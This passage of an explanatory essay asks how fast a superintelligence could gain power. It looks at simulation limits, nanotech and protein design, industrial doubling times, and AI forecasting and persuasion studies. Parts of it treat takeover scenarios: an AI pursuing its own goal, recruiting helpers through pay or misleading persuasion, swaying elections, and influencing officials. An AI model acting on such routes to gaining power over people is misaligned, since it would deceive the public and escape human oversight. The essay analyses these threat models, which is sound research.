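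The most popular shortcut is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the list of joint positions with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. In principle, the density determines a material's lowest energy exactly, but nobody has a usable exact formula for how the electrons affect one another, so physicists use approximations. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that no efficient method can supply the exact formula for every system, unless some problems that seem too hard even for quantum computers turn out to be easy. Their proof concerns the worst case, so it may not apply to the materials an engineer would choose.

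titotal illustrates the trade-off with the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. A fast form of DFT called LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A slower method called GW does much better, but in the comparison titotal cites it was still 8% out for diamond and 11% out for zinc oxide. The time needed grows with *N*³ for LDA and *N*⁴ for GW. If a supercomputer took one minute to do an LDA calculation for 100 electrons, larger calculations would take roughly this long:

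| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

For small molecules, chemists often use an even more accurate method whose computing time grows with *N*⁷, so doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take 128 times as long.

These figures describe the algorithms people have, and a superintelligence might find better ones. titotal asks how anyone who hasn't studied the subject could be sure that it would. That is a good reply to people who are certain that simulation would replace experiments, but it doesn't justify certainty that simulation wouldn't, especially after AI found faster methods in 2026 for problems that experts had been stuck on for decades.

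### Do the necessary data exist?

An inaccurate simulation can still be useful if experiments have shown where it goes wrong. The online essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that nobody has done those experiments for nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have measured how each chip behaves, but nobody has measured the parts of a nanomachine this way. A superintelligence might need much less data than people do, but it would need some, and it could get that data only from good laboratories that made the parts and reported how they failed.

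Yudkowsky replied that this kind of argument had failed before. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so for a large share of natural proteins, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. He added that a designer has an easier job than AlphaFold because it can choose proteins whose folding is especially predictable.

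AlphaFold is excellent evidence that a learned model can avoid the computation that exact physics requires. It uses patterns found in known proteins instead of solving Schrödinger's equation for each new one. However, it learned those patterns from a public database of measured structures, which scientists had been adding to since 1971 and which held about 170,000 by 2020. Nobody has measured even a hundred parts of diamond-like machines. So AlphaFold's success supports Yudkowsky on proteins, but on Drexler's materials it fits the essay's argument just as well.

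Living cells prove that some nanotechnology works, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could start by using proteins to make tools for stronger materials. According to the essay, biology is a good starting point, but turning cells into a network an AI could control would probably take a lot of research. titotal wonders whether a floppy protein could hold a tool steadily enough to place atoms, and what would stop the sticky tools from bonding to each other.

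The best reply to the essay is that engineers don't have to predict everything. In a passage that one reader quoted in the discussion, Drexler writes that scientists look for the unknown while engineers avoid it. They add safety margins and choose designs in which the unpredictable details don't matter. For example, a water pipe still delivers water to the tap even though nobody can predict the swirls inside it.

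Blue and colleagues provide a good example on the scale of atoms. They wanted a tool that would remove silicon atoms without leaving carbon behind. Replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon raised the energy of the bond at its end to 5.488 eV and made the energy difference between the two bonds about ten times larger. They also shortened the molecule's legs so that it could stand in fewer ways. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They had predicted the direction of the change, and the margin was so wide that they didn't need an accurate calculation.

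A superintelligence that found an equally wide margin for every step could skip many of its tests. But a self-copying machine would need a large set of reactions that all have wide margins and don't interfere with one another, and nobody knows whether such a set exists.

A reader of titotal's investigation guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50% chance of inventing some kind of nanofactory within a few years, but admitted making up the number. titotal was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible. He doubted that a million superintelligences could invent it in a year, because they would first have to build enough laboratories. The two roughly agreed on what physics allows, so their dispute was mainly about how many experiments the work would take and how quickly anyone could do them.

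### Learned models of atoms

Neural networks have already greatly reduced the computation that simulation requires. A machine-learned force field predicts the force on each atom in a group from the atoms' positions. After training on DFT calculations, it gives similar answers thousands of times faster, because its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2025, Meta and its partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations for training these models. Producing it took about six billion hours of processor time, but researchers don't have to repeat that work for each new molecule.

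A network trained to imitate DFT reproduces its errors, but other networks are designed to correct them. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft used very accurate calculations on small molecules to train one called Skala, which supplies a better approximate formula for DFT. Its typical error for the energy that holds a small molecule together was about 0.04 eV, much less than with most older formulas but still about as large as the gap between the two bonds in the carbon experiments. Learned models could therefore help an AI choose reactions in which the intended outcome is favored by a wide energy margin, but they can't yet reliably predict the outcome when the margin is small.

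### Proteins designed by GPT-6

AI has advanced furthest in designing proteins, where it has far more data. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then filled in the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 proteins (10.9%) bound to their targets. The developers of RFdiffusion, an older specialised program, had reported 19% on a partly different set of targets.

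A success rate of one in nine shows skill. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random proteins for ones that bind ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells, and estimated that only about one in 10¹¹ could. The comparison is rough because the targets were different, but chance clearly can't explain a success rate so much higher.

The models did better when they started from something that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. This supports the claim that a designer can improve its odds by staying close to what people already understand.

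Tests are still necessary because nearly nine out of ten designs didn't bind, even after the specialised models had removed the ones that looked worst. Suppose a machine needed 20 new proteins, each with an independent 10.9% chance of working. If the designer made one version of each and assembled the machine without testing them, the chance that all 20 worked would be about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹. If the designer first tested 52 versions of each, the chance of finding a working version of every protein would be 95%. That would take 1,040 tests, which a laboratory could run at the same time.

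Such a low success rate is therefore only a modest obstacle for an AI with access to a good laboratory, but it would prevent an AI that had to get everything right the first time from succeeding.

### From binding to self-copying

Binding to a target is only one job, and a fairly simple one, for a protein. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, notes that researchers would still have to test whether the proteins bind only to that target, stay stable, have the intended effect and are safe. A self-copying machine also has to collect materials and energy, make all its own parts, assemble them so that they work together, and copy its instructions.

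The simplest cells show how much it takes to build a machine that copies itself. In 2016, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had reduced a bacterium to 473 genes, and that it could still grow and divide in a rich mixture of nutrients. They had made it by removing genes from a cell that already worked, and they didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did.

A superintelligence would probably understand such a cell much sooner than people will, and it could use proteins, ribosomes and decades of published data. Protein-based machines are therefore a much better candidate for rapid progress than Drexler's diamond factories, for which researchers have barely begun to collect data. The time needed would depend mostly on how many rounds of building and testing had to be done in sequence. If each round took two weeks, ten rounds would take about five months and a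 hundred would take nearly four years. Nobody has listed the parts of such a machine in enough detail to say whether ten or a hundred rounds is the closer estimate.

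## How fast could machines expand industry?

Someone who has a working design still has to build it, often in large numbers. If today's mines, factories and power stations can't supply enough, the wait depends on how quickly industry can grow. When machines can make more machines, growth compounds, and the simplest measure of its speed is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. After a time *t*, an industry with a doubling time of *T* will have grown by a factor of

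2^(*t*/*T*).

An industry must double about ten times to grow a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). That would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month. An economy growing at 3% a year, roughly the world's present rate, doubles about every 23 years, so it would need more than two centuries.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how fast industry could grow once AI can do all the thinking. They expect three stages:

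1. AIs direct human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories.
3. Machines shrink, because small things are quicker to build, until they work at the scale of molecules.

*The Industrial Explosion* multiplies three rough guesses to get its tenfold rise in output. AI supervision could make each worker twice as productive, better management could make organisations three times as productive, and twice as many people could do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. One reader objected that the best workers may be many times better than the average, which would make the gain larger. A shortage of equipment could make it much smaller, since even workers with perfect instructions can't make ten times as much steel in the same furnaces.

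In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar think robots could double in number in about a year, using today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. One of their two estimates starts from US manufacturers, which in 2022 added about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and they think AI management could make this two to four times faster.

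The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot, earning the wage of a productive manual worker, would have to work to pay for its own construction. The simplest version gives five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years, partly because robots need factories and tools. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

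Both methods rely on today's prices, and the first counts the output of breweries and clothing factories, which can't make machine tools. Davidson and Hadshar present the result as a rough order of magnitude, and in one passage they describe it as "a few years".

They also expect robots to become easier to make with practice. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. Ten doublings would then take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 years, or about five years and four months.

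Some robot industries already grow this fast. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Production of robotic arms, a much older industry, was doubling only every eight years. Epoch AI also found that production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times faster during the most comparable emergencies, such as the Second World War. But a small industry can buy its steel, motors and chips from a much larger economy. If the whole economy has to double, the suppliers of those goods have to double too.

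### What industries need from one another

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tries to account for those suppliers in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

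If a dollar's worth of equipment in a single industry can produce 59 cents' worth of new equipment a year, after paying for materials and repairs, the industry's growth rate is 0.59 a year and its doubling time is ln 2/0.59 years, or about 14 months. Binder's calculation applies the same principle to all the industries together, so steel mills can't outgrow their electricity supply.

The next table starts with free labour and factories that run day and night, then adds one obstacle at a time.

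| Obstacle added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference. One reader asked who would be buying a car every other day in such a fast-growing economy. In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder points out that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or three to four doublings. A thousandfold expansion would take about ten doublings, so someone would need a reason to want the remaining six or seven, such as an arms race or a project in space.

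The first doubling would also be slow, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more years to double again. A thousandfold expansion requires about ten doublings, so it would take about fifteen years if the remaining eight took 14 months each.

Other production methods could speed this up. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices and other facilities that exist only for human workers, and allows equipment to be cheaper and less durable. He also lets industries return to methods from as early as 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery. Those methods were a disadvantage when workers were expensive, but would help if robot labour were cheap. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between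 four and eight months.

Beyond that, construction delays become increasingly important. In a simple version of Binder's model, a delay of τ between producing equipment and putting it to use reduces the growth rate from μ to the value of λ that satisfies

λ = μe^(−λτ).

If new equipment takes six months to build, an economy that would otherwise double every six months doubles about every nine. If its equipment became ten times as productive, the economy would grow only 3.4 times as fast. A superintelligence that wanted faster growth would therefore have to shorten construction as well as invent better machines.

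### Solar power that doubles in weeks

In Binder's model of an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity, power generation is the slowest industry to reproduce itself. He therefore asks how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day would do so in ten days. An economy that depended on such panels couldn't grow faster than they could supply the energy to make more panels, even if everything else required no energy.

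Binder's minimal solar power system uses thin plastic sheets that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The panels would last only one year, compared with about 25 for present solar farms. This short life would be acceptable because a rapidly growing economy would soon have far more new panels than old ones. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days.

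That allows a doubling time of about seven days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises it to 13 days, and allowing time for construction and processing raises it to 16. Binder considers four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines. Their doubling times stay between about 10 days and a month, even with up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain.

The system uses solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. It would also run out of land. By Binder's figures, the world now uses about 18 terawatts, and panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes between eight and nine doublings, so even a perfect system couldn't expand a thousandfold on land alone. If it doubled every 16 days, it would reach that limit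 in less than five months.

Even if the power supply could double in weeks, the whole economy might not. In Binder's model of the economy with present technology, making energy free would shorten the minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. The industries that make machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

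In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that advanced chips could easily become the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips would make up only a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but he hadn't investigated them in detail. Even a cheap part can delay everything that needs it if it takes years to make.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) applied similar reasoning to the whole solar system. They wanted to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also spread between galaxies, which would make the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors then power the launch of self-copying probes towards every reachable galaxy.

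The machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into usable power
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years

On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors would supply enough energy in a year to lift the material for about 135 more. Five years of work would multiply the area nearly 700 times, so about six five-year rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation takes 31 years. They say the details matter little as long as each round powers the next, which is true of most of the figures but not of the five-year delay. With a fifty-year delay, the project would take centuries instead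 of decades.

Once complete, the swarm could power all the launches in six hours or less if the self-copying part of each probe weighed 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base that weight on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne machine that Freitas described in 1980. With that machine, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket.

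Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will develop AI and self-copying machines "over the next few millennia", and they count the 31 years only from that point.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Robots double in about a year (Davidson and Hadshar) | AI and robots can do all the work; today's prices are a fair guide; AI management greatly speeds up factories |
| Industry doubles in about 14 months (Binder) | Affordable machines replace every worker; industry has already shifted towards making machinery; owners reinvest everything |
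| Solar power doubles in about 16 days (Binder) | Robot labour is abundant; the new cells and batteries last a year; factories stand close together; no other industry grows more slowly |
| Probes leave for other galaxies within decades (Armstrong and Sandberg) | AI and self-copying machines already exist; the estimates for Mercury are right; a 30-gram machine can copy itself from raw rock |

All four results depend on full automation. If people still had to do some of the work, the number of people could limit growth.

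### When one input stays scarce

Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of its inputs. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two equally important inputs, it is

*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output, *X* is the work machines can do and *Z* is the work they can't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose *X* and *Z* both start at 1 and only *X* grows.

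| Amount of machine work (*X*) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 |

When σ is 2, people can use more machine work to make up for the shortage of other work, but when σ is 0.5, output can never more than double, however much the machines do. The second case has the same formula as Amdahl's law with half of the original work sped up. Ramani and Wang, in a 2023 essay on why AI may not transform the economy, give the example of AI that makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't help with construction. People who need buildings can't use articles instead, so the economy might only double.

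Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links" and cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) is about 0.4 to 0.5. This is good evidence that, in today's economy, extra machines are a poor replacement for missing workers. It doesn't show what would happen if a machine could do everything a worker does. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any one task, and the bottleneck comes from the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

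History supports their emphasis on those tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much US productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. In one version of their paper, 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened, and in another, nearly all of it would not have.

Their forecast is correspondingly cautious. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without AI, and 19% higher by 2060. They also found that two very different futures look similar for the first 75 years. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. In the other, people always keep a few tasks and growth eventually slows down.

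Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. They also calibrated the model to past automation. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence that could automate most tasks within a few years.

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, displaced workers could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. He expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings. Production could grow a thousandfold only if people were needed for no more than one task in a thousand, or if they also became more productive.

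Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks would matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models in which tasks that are hard to improve limit growth even after AI automates much of research. It also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bottlenecks could also slow the improvement of AI itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible shortages of human researchers, data, and computing power for experiments and training.

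*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model in which physical work can remain a bottleneck even with unlimited computing power. This result depends on the assumption that there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing could automate. It is hard to think of such a task in mining or manufacturing. People do all of those jobs now with ordinary hands and eyes, so a capable enough machine should be able to do them.

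Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Economists usually forecast the value of everything people buy, including childcare and live music, which people may always want from other people. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and electricity, which machines could double every year while the total value of the economy grew much more slowly. Physical output would matter more to a superintelligence that wanted to build spacecraft.

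### Studying the technology as well as the AI

Overall economic growth is also a poor guide to how soon particular technologies will arrive. An economy a thousand times larger could run a thousand times as many drug trials, but a ten-year trial would still take ten years. This is one reason Epoch AI, in its July 2026 essay, wants forecasters to choose one technology, state what the AIs can do and estimate how long the work would take. The technology might be a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each AI might match a skilled remote worker and run on a single H100 chip. Researchers could then change an assumption, for example by making the AIs a hundred times faster, and see how much the estimate changed. If it hardly changed, something other than thinking would be causing the delay.

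Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, which Epoch AI gives as a success for exploratory engineering, shows how much a simple calculation can establish. He found that a rocket's final speed depends on how fast its exhaust leaves and how much of its starting mass is fuel. To gain a speed *v* with exhaust speed *u*, the rocket's mass at launch, divided by its mass after burning the fuel, must be

e^(*v*/*u*).

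A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket burning liquid hydrogen with oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, needs about 13 tonnes at launch for each tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, which gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, it would need more than 70,000 tonnes, so Tsiolkovsky could rule out gunpowder without building a rocket.

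Epoch AI's other main example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke. In 1945, he proposed putting three satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Each would circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same place, and together they could relay radio and television almost everywhere. The technology to do this arrived about 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbits, but he got some of the engineering wrong, since he expected crews to live on board.

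Epoch AI admits that it selected these successes, and even they support only part of its proposal. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that a technology could work, but Epoch AI also wants to know how long it would take to develop. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge in their own paper that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to estimate when or how anyone could build it.

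Epoch AI could think of only one public study that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power. Robots and chips would be the obvious next subjects, because Binder suspects they could limit growth more than energy does.

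## Does intelligence give power over people and institutions?

Anyone who wants to build robot factories needs land, permits and money, which other people control. Many other goals also require people to agree, obey or at least not interfere, so a machine that could design almost anything might still fail to get a town council's approval for its plans.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People get most of their power from technology, they argue. By that standard, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with early humans, who had similar brains but no technology.

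They conclude that AI will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI, because every advance in AI also gives people a better tool. They also conclude that AI's abilities could keep growing without AI gaining dangerous power, as long as people restrict what each system can access and check what it does.

The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites a half-joking 2017 paper that used the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single definition, so nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The group thinks intelligence works the same way. This is a good answer to the objection that intelligence can't be measured on one scale, but it doesn't address the point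 about power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first conclusion has a different weakness. It compares an AI with people who have AI assistants, which assumes that the assistants are about as capable as the AI and work loyally for those people. If the most capable system were the one pursuing its own goal, people would have to rely on weaker ones. AIs can also use tools, including email, bank accounts and software. But people still own most of the world's tools, so an AI's power would depend heavily on how well it could predict what people will do and persuade them to help.

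Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three things that limit human performance: computation, as in chess; the nature of the task, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. Only the first gives a fast machine an overwhelming advantage, and he thinks most tasks aren't like chess.

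### Forecasting tournaments

The prediction about forecasting depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody can find out more. A common way to grade forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% can expect to score

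0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and no mind could expect to do better. One who says 60% can expect 0.22. If trained people are already that close to the minimum, even a superintelligence has hardly any headroom.

But the minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with a reliable private poll might be able to say 95% where everyone else says 70%. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since people with better methods have overtaken each generation's best forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant the limit to be a fixed number. Better polls and training will improve forecasts, but they think a skilled team with fairly simple tools can learn almost everything the available data can tell us.

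The forecasting website Metaculus has been testing something close to this by comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
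| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did, while −0.26 means that the two were almost identical. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either side could actually be ahead by as much as six points. Four of the ten individual professionals beat every bot. But the bots probably weren't the best anyone could build. In spring, Metaculus had 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions, and according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, hobbyists made seven of the top ten.

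A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, scores AI systems against them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported several more such systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

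Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams are known to do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also asks whether the AIs do more than copy betting prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price for some questions, and one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters.

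People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. A bot came third in spring 2026, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer contest. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with the company behind the third-placed bot, and he thinks he used to overrate human judgement, which often substitutes for analysis that would take people too long. For one question, the company's bot read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. A forecaster who reads more can reduce error that would be irreducible with less information.

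Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no bot has clearly outdone the best human forecasters. But the bots went from far behind the best forecasters to matching them in about a year, and a system on its way to surpassing them would also match them at some point. Scott Alexander, who writes for the AI Futures Project, treats the prediction as a test in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If bots plateau near the best humans, he will take Narayanan and Kapoor's other doubts more seriously, and he expects a decisive answer by mid-2028. A plateau would still be ambiguous if the bots were relying on human forecasts and betting prices, because bots that copy those sources can't get far ahead of them.

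A bot that only matches the accuracy of human forecasters is already useful if it is cheaper. Alexander asked a bot whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A human superforecaster gave him 5–10%, but he estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation with such a bot could check every decision this way, although chaos would still make some events impossible to forecast.

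### Changing an opinion and changing what someone does

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, which few persuasion experiments measure. They criticise a set of Google DeepMind tests in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure. Neither kind of test shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

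AI is good at changing opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. But these humans were other participants, not trained debaters.

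The largest study is Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who were initially opposed. It worked by making many factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. After ordinary conversations with two of the models, roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

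Opinions about candidates are harder to change, at least in the United States. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

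A four-point shift changes the preferred candidate only for people near the middle of the scale, so it doesn't mean that 4% of people change their vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 24 still prefers the same candidate. Participants are also paid for their attention, whereas voters can close the window or hear the other side's chatbot next. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on ordinary campaigning, such as leaflets and doorstep visits, and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections was zero. Even so, less than 1% of the vote can decide a close election, so a small effect on millions of people could let an AI decide who governs, though not what the winner does.

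*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while an AI or a human tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. They followed the AI 68% of the time and human persuaders, who were paid for success, 60% of the time. When the AI argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The participants didn't knowingly give up the small sums they lost, because the AI had misled them about which answer would pay.

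Fraudsters use the same method for much larger sums. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, so ordinary human skill is enough to make some people act disastrously against their own interests. If one person in 10,000 would do what an AI asked, it could find 10,000 helpers by contacting 100 million people. But the other 99.99 million could report it, and the method wouldn't help it control a particular judge or general, who would probably not be among the 10,000.

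An AI with money could pay people to help it, which would be easier than persuading them. Employers get millions of people to work on other people's goals this way, and few of those people ask what the goals are ultimately for. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about persuasion, an AI could still get a lot of human help.

### Knowing what a city needs

Pay and persuasion work less well when a plan needs many people to agree and some of them would lose by it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, describes a talk by an AI engineer who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. What stops them is other people:

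- residents don't want to pay more for water
- unionised water workers fear that automation will take their jobs
- business owners don't want anyone to dig up the streets
- the finance minister has other priorities
- armed gangs make money by reselling water at extortionate prices

He concludes that a superintelligence might understand all these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them".

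People have sometimes overcome institutional resistance. When Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, in 1993, it served about a quarter of the city and lost 72% of its water to leaks and theft. He dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful customers pay. When he tried to fit a meter at a general's house, the general put a gun to his head, and Chan came back with armed police. By 2008 the authority served about 90% of the city and lost 6% of its water.

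Skill made a difference in Phnom Penh, since other cities with similar problems and similar aid did much worse. A superintelligence advising every water manager in the world might produce many more such successes. But the work took fifteen years, and Chan had foreign money, the prime minister's support and police who would follow him to the general's door. An adviser without that authority could only have told him what to do.

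The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor partly applies to Fukuyama too. Its members argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, even if the most cautious institutions hold back. Hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools, for example, yet 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without asking their employers. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. The reply suggests that AI companies with a superintelligence could use it to influence officials and cut red tape.

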